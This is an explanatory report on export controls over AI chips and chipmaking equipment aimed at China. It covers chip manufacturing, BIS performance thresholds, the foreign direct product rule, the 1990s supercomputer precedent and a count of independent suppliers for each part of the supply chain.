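# Export controls on AI hardware: how the number of capable suppliers decides whether they work

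## How AI chips are made and how export controls reach them

Export controls on AI hardware are government rules that stop companies from shipping AI chips, or the machines that make them, to certain buyers without a licence. An AI chip here is a processor built to train or run AI models in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series. The United States has the most extensive controls, and China is their main target. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most of them. The Netherlands and Japan have narrower controls on chipmaking tools, the machines that print, etch, deposit and inspect the layers of a chip.

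US officials say the controls mainly aim to limit the computing power available to China's military and to the Chinese companies that develop the most capable AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the first broad controls in October 2022, citing China's drive to modernise its armed forces and its strategy of "military-civil fusion", which puts civilian technology to military use. In the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, officials wrote that they do not want companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips, because they feared this could lead to better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

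Officials have given other reasons too. The January 2026 rule on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority" (Federal Register, 2026), which is a commercial goal as much as a military one. The law firm Pillsbury reports that President Trump announced these sales in December 2025 in exchange for a 25% fee for the US government. If the government can charge for permission to export, it can also use that permission in bargaining. Another law firm, Miller & Chevalier (2026), noted that export controls were increasingly used as a tool of foreign policy in 2025 and early 2026, and were less tied to national security than before.

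An export control achieves little, whatever its aim, if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. The number of other suppliers depends on what the control covers: the finished chip, the memory inside it, chip manufacturing services, or one of the machines in the factory.

### From design to data centre

To make an AI chip, engineers at a company such as Nvidia or Huawei first use electronic design automation software to lay out tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic. They produce a data file that describes the layout. Most chip designers own no factory, so they send the file to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. TSMC in Taiwan is the most advanced foundry, and SMIC is China's leading one.

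The foundry starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, and builds the circuits on it layer by layer. One machine deposits a film, another coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, a third uses light to print a pattern on the coating, and a fourth etches away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. After an inspection, the cycle repeats. An advanced chip requires hundreds of steps and dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the think tank IAPS. Machines account for 70–80% of the $10–20 billion cost of a new factory.

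The printing step, lithography, largely determines how fine a chip's circuits can be. Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) lithography shines light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through a film of water on the wafer, which sharpens the image. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) lithography uses light of 13.5 nanometres and can print in one exposure features that a DUV machine needs several aligned exposures to produce. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that this "multipatterning" lowers output and raises both costs and the risk of faults. EUV machines cost up to nearly $400 million each, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

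Foundries sell manufacturing in generations called process nodes, with names such as "7 nm" and "3 nm". The number once described a length on the chip but is now little more than a label. The measure that matters is transistor density. By Epoch AI's figures, TSMC's N3P node fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, and the best process that SMIC has in mass production fits 113 million.

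Once the layers are complete, the wafer yields a set of dies, the individual rectangles of silicon. The printing equipment limits a single die to about 850 square millimetres. Some dies contain a defect that ruins them, and the yield is the share that work. Because defects fall fairly evenly over the wafer, a large die is likelier to contain one. In the simplest model,

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Take an invented rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre. About 26% of dies of 665 square millimetres would then work, against 45% of dies of 400 square millimetres. These are roughly the two sizes that Huawei has used. Its Ascend 910C has two dies of the larger size and its successor, the Ascend 950, two of the smaller. Epoch AI thinks yield the likely reason, since Huawei now depends much more on SMIC, whose process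 is less mature.

A processor also needs a fast supply of data. Most leading AI chips get it from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked ordinary memory dies connected to the processor by thousands of very short wires. Memory companies make HBM in their own factories. In the packaging stage, the foundry or a specialist packaging company mounts the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon that usually carries only wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large processor dies with eight stacks of HBM. A fault at this stage is expensive because it can waste all the good silicon in the package.

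The packaged chips go into servers. Nvidia's main server designs for the H100 hold four or eight of them, with fast links between the chips. Data centres then join the servers into larger systems, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. A data centre's owner can use this computing power or rent it out over the internet. A customer who rents never takes delivery of a chip, so a rule that restricts shipping chips to that customer does not apply. Some Chinese firms have had access to advanced computing in foreign data centres this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. BIS issued its November 2026 rule largely to restrict the practice.

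### Measuring a chip's computing power

A control on "advanced" chips needs a line between those and all the others. BIS draws it mainly with total processing performance (TPP), which it defines in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, and these operations make up most of the computing in AI models. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" usually equals the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. A chip can generally process more 8-bit numbers per second than 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit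 length puts both speeds on one scale. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

The H100 shows how the sum goes, and where it can go wrong. On its product page Nvidia lists a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit numbers. A footnote in an H100 datasheet from Nvidia (2024) explains that speeds of this kind assume sparsity and halve without it. Sparsity is a shortcut that works when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, explain. BIS counts only the speed without it. So the H100's TPP is:

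- at 16 bits: 1,979 ÷ 2 × 16 = 15,832
- at 8 bits: 3,958 ÷ 2 × 8 = 15,832

For 64-bit numbers, which matter more in scientific computing than in AI, the H100 performs 67 trillion operations per second. That would give a TPP of only 4,288, but BIS uses the chip's highest figure, which is more than three times the main US threshold of 4,800. BIS also controls some chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 based on their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor dies.

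Researchers use the same arithmetic to add up stocks of different chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak computing power of one H100, so a chip's value in this unit is its TPP divided by the H100's 15,832. Huawei's Ascend 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 8,000, or about half an H100-equivalent. The November 2026 rule applies to data centres that supply certain foreign companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 758 H100-equivalents.

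A chip's H100-equivalent figure is based on its specifications and leaves out memory, the links between chips, and software. Huawei sells two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same processor dies, but one has memory that moves 4 terabytes per second and the other 1.6. Both count as half an H100, although the slower version will do worse on any task that has to fetch a lot of data from memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips in general to fall short of their H100-equivalent figures in practice, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

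### How a US control works

BIS gets its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations, cover exports from the United States, onward shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS may change them without prior notice or public comment, and it has changed them often.

Exporters usually start with the control list, which gives technical descriptions of the goods, software and technology it covers. The entry for AI chips, 3A090, contains the thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) and also covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately. The exporter then has to check whether a listed item needs a licence for its destination. The chips in 3A090 need one for China, among other destinations.

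The effect of the licence requirement depends on how BIS reviews applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS normally refuses them, so the requirement is almost a ban. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its facts. In January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China, subject to conditions. The chips stayed on the control list, and sellers still needed a licence.

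Other controls depend on the buyer or the use. The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations that may not receive specified goods without a licence, even if those goods would not otherwise need one. The United States imposed such a requirement on Huawei in 2019, as the Washington think tank CSIS recounts in *Balancing the Ledger*. End-use controls require a licence for particular purposes. For example, a seller needs a licence for an otherwise unrestricted machine if it knows that the buyer will use the machine to make advanced AI chips.

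All this is straightforward for goods exported from the United States. Much of the chip industry is elsewhere, and two further rules decide when a foreign-made product falls under US law. Under the de minimis rule, US rules apply to the whole product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, which is 25% for most destinations, including China. BIS dropped this threshold for its November 2026 control on data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an American AI chip stays under that control even after a foreign company has built it into its own server.

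The foreign direct product rule applies to items based on how they were made, so it can cover an item that contains no American parts. In *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) subjects a foreign-made item to US regulations if it is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where a major component, such as an essential machine, is itself such a product. The rule dates from 1959, according to the law-journal comment *Out of Control*, and now exists in several versions. BIS wrote one for Huawei and in 2022 used it as the model for a version aimed at other Chinese organisations on the Entity List, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. BIS added further versions in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to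 Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

Suppose a German company designs a data-centre chip with a TPP of 9,000 and has a foundry in Taiwan make it. A cloud company in Shanghai orders ten thousand. The chips would fly from Taipei to Shanghai without touching the United States, and they contain no American parts, so the de minimis rule does not apply. But the foundry etches and inspects its wafers with machines based on American technology, which makes the chips a foreign direct product. Because a TPP of 9,000 puts them in entry 3A090 and they are going to China, the seller needs a licence from BIS and would very probably not get one. The more lenient review of January 2026 covers only exports from the United States, so it could apply to an H200 shipped from there, but comparable chips shipped from abroad still face a presumption of denial.

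BIS has this power over the sale only because the foundry uses American technology. If a foundry could make the same chip without it, the rule would not apply, and Washington would have to persuade the foundry's own government to refuse the sale. *Out of Control* also argues that each expansion of the rule increases its tension with international and US law, but that companies are unlikely to challenge it successfully in court.

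### The main measures, 2019 to 2026

A year after the first broad controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Most later measures tightened the same structure or extended it to new items and places. An exception is the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced.

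| Date | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Dutch government, at US urging, blocks sales of EUV machines to China | IAPS |
| 2019 | The United States requires licences for sales to Huawei | CSIS |
| 2020 | BIS applies the foreign direct product rule to Huawei | Export Compliance Training Institute |
| 7 October 2022 | BIS controls AI chips, chipmaking tools and supercomputer uses | Bureau of Industry and Security |
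| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of advanced chipmaking tools | CSIS |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS tightens the 2022 controls | CSIS |
| December 2024 | BIS adds controls on HBM and on more chipmaking tools | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| 16 January 2025 | BIS requires foundries and packaging companies to check the chips they make | Bureau of Industry and Security |
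| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS moves H200-class exports to China to case-by-case review | Federal Register |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to AI chips and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule | Bureau of Industry and Security |

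## Testing whether an item can be controlled

A government can put any item on a control list, but whether that keeps the item from buyers depends on facts officials can check in advance, such as who else makes it and how easily it changes hands. Several official texts set out what to check. The United States went through this process with supercomputers in the 1990s, and the results bear directly on AI hardware.

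### The official tests

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agrees by consensus which arms and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) its members should control. Its criteria for dual-use goods, in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Comp. of Best Practice Documents* (2018), start with importance: the item should be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. Members then consider:

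- whether countries outside the group can supply it
- whether members can control its export effectively
- whether they can write a clear and objective specification of it
- whether another control regime already covers it, in which case they should normally leave it off.

Members adopted the first version of the criteria in 1994, and the group still posts its criteria beside the current lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page. The criteria are not weighted and set no threshold for listing an item, so a member can accept that suppliers outside the group sell an item and still argue for listing it.

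Congress showed the same concern in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act's statement of policy declares multilateral controls the most effective. It adds that controls the United States applies alone are generally less effective when the item is widely available abroad, and that officials should use them only to protect specific national security and foreign policy interests. For "emerging and foundational technologies", the act requires officials to consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread. The Wassenaar criteria do not include the effect on American development, which matters because a company that loses foreign sales has less money for the research that keeps it ahead.

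There may be few technologies that pass this test. In *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies*, Eric Hirschhorn suggested that the category of technologies Congress had asked officials to identify was close to a "null set", meaning almost empty, and that this might explain their slow progress.

The most detailed official test is older. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, foreign availability exists when an item meets four conditions:

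- Available in fact: the target country makes the item or can get it from a third country.
- Non-US source: the supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
- Sufficient quantity: the supply is large enough to make the US control ineffective.
- Comparable quality: the item resembles the American one in function, technological approach, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control.

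A company can ask for an assessment at any time. BIS then gathers evidence, which may include sales receipts, catalogues, photographs and exhibits at trade fairs, and the Secretary of Commerce has four months to decide. If the Secretary finds foreign availability, BIS lifts the national security control unless the President overrides the finding. An override lasts six months, and the President can extend it by up to twelve more. During the override, US officials must negotiate with the governments of the supplier countries to end the supply. If they haven't succeeded by the time the override ends, BIS has to lift the control.

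Congress gave this test force in 1988 by prohibiting unilateral national security controls except on items with no foreign availability, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). The procedure's current force is doubtful. Its text still cites the Export Administration Act, which the 2018 act largely replaced, and its list of "controlled countries" includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, NATO members since 2004. But BIS still looks at foreign availability when it studies new technologies, according to its *Emerging Technology Division* page.

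The definition of "sufficient quantity" would also fit AI chips badly. For a controlled country such as China, it means enough to meet its military needs. If the country's army needed ten thousand AI chips and domestic factories could make them, the American control would already be ineffective under this definition. But US officials also want to limit the computing power of commercial AI developers, who use far more chips than the army in this example. An analyst has to settle the purpose of a control before asking how much foreign supply would defeat it.

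### The supercomputer precedent

Supercomputers were once easy to control because they cost tens of millions of dollars and their makers built few of them. When Japanese companies began to compete with American ones in the early 1980s, the US government negotiated with Japan. From 1984 the two governments jointly regulated exports of the ten or so fastest machines, which they listed by name. In 1991 they switched to a performance threshold of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), which they later raised to 1,500.

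By 1995 ordinary computers were catching up with high-performance ones, and the Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored a study of where to set the control threshold. The study, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), began with the premises behind the policy. Controls would serve a purpose only if some important military problems required high-performance computers and hostile countries had the skill to work on them. The computers also had to have features that made control possible, or the controls would have no effect.

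The study used these premises to set a range, whose lower bound was the performance of the best computer that governments could no longer control. To find it, Goodman and colleagues looked at how companies sold each model and what owners could do with it. A maker can keep track of a dozen machines, but the companies' estimates of the number at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Selling through dealers makes tracking harder, because no single company follows a machine from the factory to the user. The market is also much larger for machines that sell for less than about half a million dollars, because a university or corporate department can buy one from its own budget. Some owners could also buy a small, unrestricted machine and upgrade it without the maker's engineers, whom manufacturers relied on to notice what customers were doing.

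Silicon Graphics' Challenge series failed nearly all these tests. The company had sold several thousand, many through third parties, and an owner could upgrade one by switching it off and inserting extra processor boards. Such machines put the lower bound at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, so they could partly predict the bound from machines already on sale. They expected it to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and exceed 16,000 by the end of the decade.

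They also checked what Russia, China and India could build for themselves. All three had made parallel computers, increasingly with Western microprocessors, but mass-market American machines had overtaken most or all of them. The control was becoming less effective mainly because American companies were selling so many powerful computers, which counting foreign rivals would not have revealed.

The upper bound came from military needs. The researchers asked specialists for the least powerful computer on which they could do each job, since many used a far more powerful one than they needed. Above the lower bound of 4,000 MTOPS, they found a group of research and development uses that started at about 7,000. Military operations such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles started at about 10,000. A threshold above 7,000 would therefore have freed computers suitable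 for some of these uses from control, and one below 4,000 would have been unenforceable. The study concluded that governments could no longer control the computing power needed for many other uses, including the design of a basic nuclear weapon.

According to Georgia Tech's page on *Building on the Basics*, the study provided much of the basis for the policy that President Clinton announced in October 1995. The threshold for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia rose to 7,000 MTOPS in 1996. It reached 28,000 in August 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in 2002 (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). The 2002 threshold was almost a thousand times the 1991 level.

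Officials kept updating the lower bound but neglected the upper one. They set the threshold at 28,000 MTOPS because the industry expected a 26,000-MTOPS machine to be widely available in early 2001. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the President's report on the change covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses that needed computing power up to the new threshold. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) notes that the case for a 190,000-MTOPS threshold again focused on availability.

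Clusters then made the approach unworkable. A cluster is a set of ordinary computers networked to share a task. Goodman and colleagues had given clusters little weight in 1995 because the networks were ten to a hundred times worse than the connections inside an integrated machine. Clusters did well on problems that split into independent pieces but badly on others, such as weather prediction. But networks improved, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that by 2000 people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new threshold, from readily available parts. A research centre in India, a restricted country, had its own cluster. GAO called the licensing of individual machines ineffective.

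The control may still have caused some difficulty. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because staff who lacked the maker's software had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

AI data centres are also clusters, but they are built from specialised chips, whereas clusters in 2000 used mass-market microprocessors that companies expected to produce in tens of thousands a month. US thresholds now apply to each chip. A buyer can still connect many weaker chips that fall below the threshold, but this takes more electricity and networking.

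### Why the last few suppliers matter most

Suppose that a buyer normally takes 20% of the world's supply of some item, and that a coalition of governments stops its companies from selling to that buyer. The outsiders can redirect everything they make to the buyer, because their former customers can switch to the coalition's companies. The most that they can cover is

share of the buyer's needs = (1 − c) ÷ b

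where c is the coalition's share of world supply and b is the buyer's. The answer cannot exceed 100%. With 95% of supply in the coalition, the outsiders have 5%, which is a quarter of what the buyer needs. With 99% in the coalition, they can cover only a twentieth.

| Coalition's share of world supply | Buyer's needs that outsiders can cover | The same if outsiders double their output |
|---|---|---|
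| 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 50% | 100% |
| 95% | 25% | 50% |
| 99% | 5% | 10% |

In this example, a coalition with 80% of the market only inconveniences the buyer. Each percentage point above 80% deprives the buyer of another 5% of what it needs.

The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger reach a more general result in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024). In their model, a government's power over another country depends on the losses it can threaten to cause by withholding inputs. That power grows disproportionately as the government approaches control of the whole supply.

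A standard demand formula shows why. Suppose that the outsiders can sell as much as the buyer wants at their usual price, but that their products are imperfect substitutes for the coalition's. Losing the coalition's products then multiplies the buyer's effective cost of the input by

(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

Here s is the share of the buyer's spending on the input that used to go to the coalition, and σ, which must be above 1, measures how easily one supplier's product replaces another's. If σ is 3, the cost rises to 1.4 times its original level when s is 50%, 4.5 times at 95% and 10 times at 99%. Going from 95% to 99% therefore adds more to the cost than going from zero to 95%. If the products are much closer substitutes, with σ at 11, a 99% share raises the cost to only 1.6 times its original level.

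Under the same curve, the buyer has good reason to pay far above the market price to create a first alternative supplier, because even a small one removes a large part of the coalition's power.

All these sums hold the world still, and several things can change:

- Outsiders can expand. If their output grows by 40% a year and the buyer's needs stay constant, outsiders who start with 5% of world supply can meet those needs in full after about four years. Outsiders who start with 1% take about nine.
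- Quality can differ. If the outsiders' product does only half as much work, the 25% in the example falls to 12.5%. Some products, such as chips, allow a buyer to make up part of the difference by using more of them.
- The buyer can stockpile. Two years' worth of stock lasts about two years and eight months if outsiders cover a quarter of annual needs. Machines last longer still, because the buyer can keep using those it already has. A control on new machines mainly limits growth unless it also cuts off repairs and spare parts.
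- The coalition can leak. If smugglers divert 1% of the output of a coalition with 99% of supply, the buyer gets almost another 5% of its needs. That doubles what it has.

Once only 1% of supply is outside the coalition, enforcing the controls among existing members may do as much good as persuading the last supplier to join.

A supplier outside the controlling coalition may still depend on it. For example, the foreign direct product rule can still cover a foundry that uses American machines. The test should therefore count only independent suppliers, those that need no input the controlling states can withhold.

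### A checklist

The official criteria, the supercomputer case and the arithmetic together suggest six things to check. The table applies them to traditional supercomputers and to the clusters that replaced them, using evidence mainly from GAO and from Goodman and colleagues.

| What to check | Supercomputers in the 1980s | Clusters in the late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Independent suppliers | Few, in two countries that coordinated their controls | Few for the microprocessors, which were nearly all American designs |
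| Time for a new supplier to enter | Years: China began its Galaxy-1 in 1978 and passed it for use in 1983 | Short: people in many countries could assemble one |
| Concealment and resale | Hard: large machines that makers sold directly | Easy: small parts, many dealers, a large second-hand market |
| Dependence on servicing | High | Low, though owners had to do more work |
| Clarity of specification | High: a list of named models | Low: the MTOPS formula did not handle clusters well |
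| Civilian demand | Small and specialised | A mass market |

Having few independent suppliers is necessary for a lasting control, but the row on suppliers shows that it is not enough. American companies dominated the supply of microprocessors, yet the United States still could not control clusters because the parts were too common to track.

The value of a long entry time, meaning the time a new supplier needs to enter the market, depends on how long the control has to work. A five-year delay is valuable if the controlling states expect to use those five years, but worth much less if they need a permanent barrier. Servicing also matters. If a machine needs the maker's engineers and spare parts, the maker's government keeps some control over its use after the sale, and regular visits make the machine harder to hide. A chip that works for years without servicing provides neither of these advantages.

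Civilian demand mostly makes an item harder to control. It raises the cost of controls to the seller's own industry, makes smuggling easier to hide, and gives a new supplier customers whose purchases can fund its development. A specification has to be clear enough for an exporter to apply and reflect what the buyer cares about. MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) was easy to calculate but a poor guide to what a computer could do on a particular problem.

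The checklist only tests whether a control can hold. The analyst still needs to show that the item matters and that the buyer could use it.

Carrick Flynn made an early attempt to sort AI technologies this way in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Flynn argued against new controls on general-purpose AI software because researchers publish much of it openly, developers in many countries work on it, and anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Flynn considered chipmaking tools a much more promising target because a few companies, mainly in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, make the advanced machines that chip factories need.

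Three developments would count against Flynn's hypothesis about where control is possible. China could build its own tools faster than Flynn's reasoning implies. Finished chips could turn out to be nearly as hard to replace as the machines that make them. And some AI software could prove controllable if its developers keep it secret.

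## Counting the countries and firms that can supply each part

Independent suppliers come first on the checklist, and market shares alone will not identify them. An analyst can count them in four steps:

1. Fix the performance and the volume that the buyer needs.
2. List the firms that can deliver both.
3. Group those firms by the government that can license or refuse their exports.
4. Strike out any firm that needs inputs the controlling states can withhold.

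The firms left after step 2 are the capable suppliers, and those left after step 4 are the independent ones.

### A worked count: immersion DUV machines

Immersion DUV lithography shows how the number of suppliers can change. Outside China, only ASML and Nikon build machines that print with 193-nanometre light, according to the technology news site Tom's Hardware. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was also making immersion machines, which would bring the total to three firms. Reuters, as cited by Tom's Hardware, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, based on a single anonymous source.

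Their output differs greatly. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025. *Nikon aims to challenge ASML's dominance in ArF immersion* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that Nikon sold 11 in the year to March 2024, and *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that it sold none in the year to March 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese company aims for about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. Only ASML can therefore supply a buyer who wants fifty machines a year, while a buyer who wants ten has two possible suppliers in 2026, if Nikon can return to its earlier rate, and perhaps three in 2027.

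The three firms answer to three governments, so the number of independent suppliers depends on which governments refuse to sell. If the Netherlands refuses and Japan does not, a buyer with modest needs can still go to Nikon. If both refuse, only the Chinese firm is left, and it imports many critical components from Japan, according to Tom's Hardware, so Japan could hold up its production as well. No supplier is therefore independent of the Netherlands and Japan together, but one will be if Chinese firms learn to make the Japanese parts.

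The count also depends on how the analyst defines the item, and it is safer to define it by the buyer's task. ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, but if the item is "a machine that can print 7 nm chips", makers of immersion DUV machines count too, because SMIC reportedly used DUV equipment to make chips of that class (Lin, *Beyond TSMC and EUV*).

Firms that could enter the market quickly belong on a separate list. In October 2022 the United States controlled 11 types of advanced chipmaking tool that had no foreign substitute, so a count at the time would have included only one supplier country. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* estimated that China would probably need decades to replace these tools on its own, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Dutch and Japanese companies had stayed out of these niches because competing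 with the Americans was unprofitable. They might have entered once the controls left a large Chinese market without American competitors, so Washington wanted both governments to join the controls. Both agreed to do so in January 2023.

### The count for each part

The table below applies the four steps to the main parts of the supply chain. The required performance is that of a current leading AI chip, and the required volume is enough to fill large data centres. The controlling states are the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. These five have never agreed on a common control over everything in the table, so the column on independent suppliers shows the most they could achieve together.

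The shares are measured in different ways. CSET based those for etching and deposition tools on companies' worldwide revenue in 2024. The foundry shares, from Counterpoint Research (2026), are for the third quarter of 2026 and cover every generation of chip. The HBM shares, from its *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), are for the second quarter. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) estimates the software shares. The figure for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, is an industry estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chemical giant JSR expands to Taiwan for EUV photoresist production*. The lithography shares come from van Gerven and from Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

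| Part | Capable firms and shares | Home countries | Independent suppliers | China's best firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (100%) | Netherlands | None | None sells a machine |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML (roughly 90% in early 2025), Nikon | Netherlands, Japan | None while the Chinese maker needs Japanese parts | Reportedly Shanghai Aishengna |
| Etching and deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and others; US firms have 59% of dry etching and 61% of deposition | United States, Japan, Netherlands | Possibly Chinese firms, for some steps | NAURA and AMEC |
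| Inspection | KLA, Applied Materials, Lasertec and others; US firms dominate | United States, Japan | None for the most advanced chips | Skyverse |
| Key materials: EUV photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu (nearly 85% together) | Japan | None in volume | Several contenders, including Xuzhou B&C |
| Chip-design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA (over 85% together) | United States, Germany | None for the most advanced chips | Empyrean |
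| Leading-edge foundries | TSMC (75% of all foundry revenue), Samsung (6%), Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | None | SMIC |
| HBM | SK hynix (50%), Samsung (33%), Micron (18%) | South Korea, United States | None in volume | CXMT |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, SPIL, Amkor, Intel | Taiwan, United States | Possibly Chinese firms | JCET |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and others | United States, China and others | None | Huawei |
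| Frontier AI models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | United States | None quite at the frontier | DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot compete |
| Open-weight AI models | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and many others | China, United States, France and others | Anyone with a copy | The same three |

The last row differs from the others because the developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters for anyone to download. Governments cannot withhold these parameters once thousands of people have the file.

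In the hardware rows, by contrast, a full coalition would leave China with few or no independent suppliers. China has a firm working on nearly every part, but it needs all the hardware and software inputs to make a leading AI chip at home. A Chinese company that packages chips well, for example, still needs memory to put in the package. The controlling states can therefore block production by withholding a single input, as long as China can't make it, buy it elsewhere or design around it.

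*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) used "chokepoints" to mean inputs that advanced chips require and that only the United States and its allies can supply. The paper recommended controls on lithography machines and other advanced tools, on materials, and on the software that chip factories need. It advised against unilateral controls wherever alternative suppliers exist.

Market concentration alone doesn't make an input a chokepoint. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer*, an online map built on CSET's data, uses its darkest shade for inputs where one country's firms hold more than 75% of the market. At that threshold, the remaining 25% could still meet all the needs of a buyer who takes 20% of world supply.

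Four of the rows need more explanation.

**Etching and deposition.** Chinese toolmakers are strongest in these two steps, with about 11% of world sales in dry etching and 7% in deposition, but those sales are mostly for less demanding work. In atomic layer deposition, which builds up films one layer of atoms at a time and is critical for the finest chips, Chinese firms had less than 1% in 2024. Lin notes that AMEC's etching machines are used on TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm lines, though not for the finest features. The table entry is "possibly" because it is uncertain how well these companies would manage without foreign components.

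**Materials.** A photoresist maker has to tune its product to each foundry's process, which takes hundreds of test cycles for every new generation. A Chinese firm with a promising formula therefore faces years of trials before a foundry will depend on it. Chinese supply of resist for EUV and for 193-nanometre machines is below 5%. In data from about 2021, Lin found that Japanese, American and Taiwanese firms supplied all advanced photomasks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern.

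Three large vendors supply chip-design software, but each dominates different steps. Synopsys has over 90% of the market for the program that checks a chip's timing, and Siemens has over 85% for the one that checks whether a layout obeys the foundry's manufacturing rules. Kundojjala and colleagues report that foundries specify which of these checking programs their customers must use. Designers therefore can't simply switch vendors, and at several steps the real number of suppliers is close to one.

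**Advanced packaging.** TSMC leads, and has raised its target for its main packaging line to 125,000 wafers a month, according to Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC. Demand still exceeds its capacity. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) lists SPIL, Amkor and Intel as the firms that take the overflow. China is in a stronger position here than in lithography, since four of the world's ten largest contract packaging and testing companies are Chinese. But American firms make 65% of the fabrication tools for advanced packaging, and Japanese firms make 15%.

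### Many designers, few manufacturers

Far more firms design AI chips than supply any of the other hardware listed. Among US firms, Nvidia sells the most AI chips, and AMD competes with it. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres and cloud customers, and Microsoft and Meta have similar programmes.

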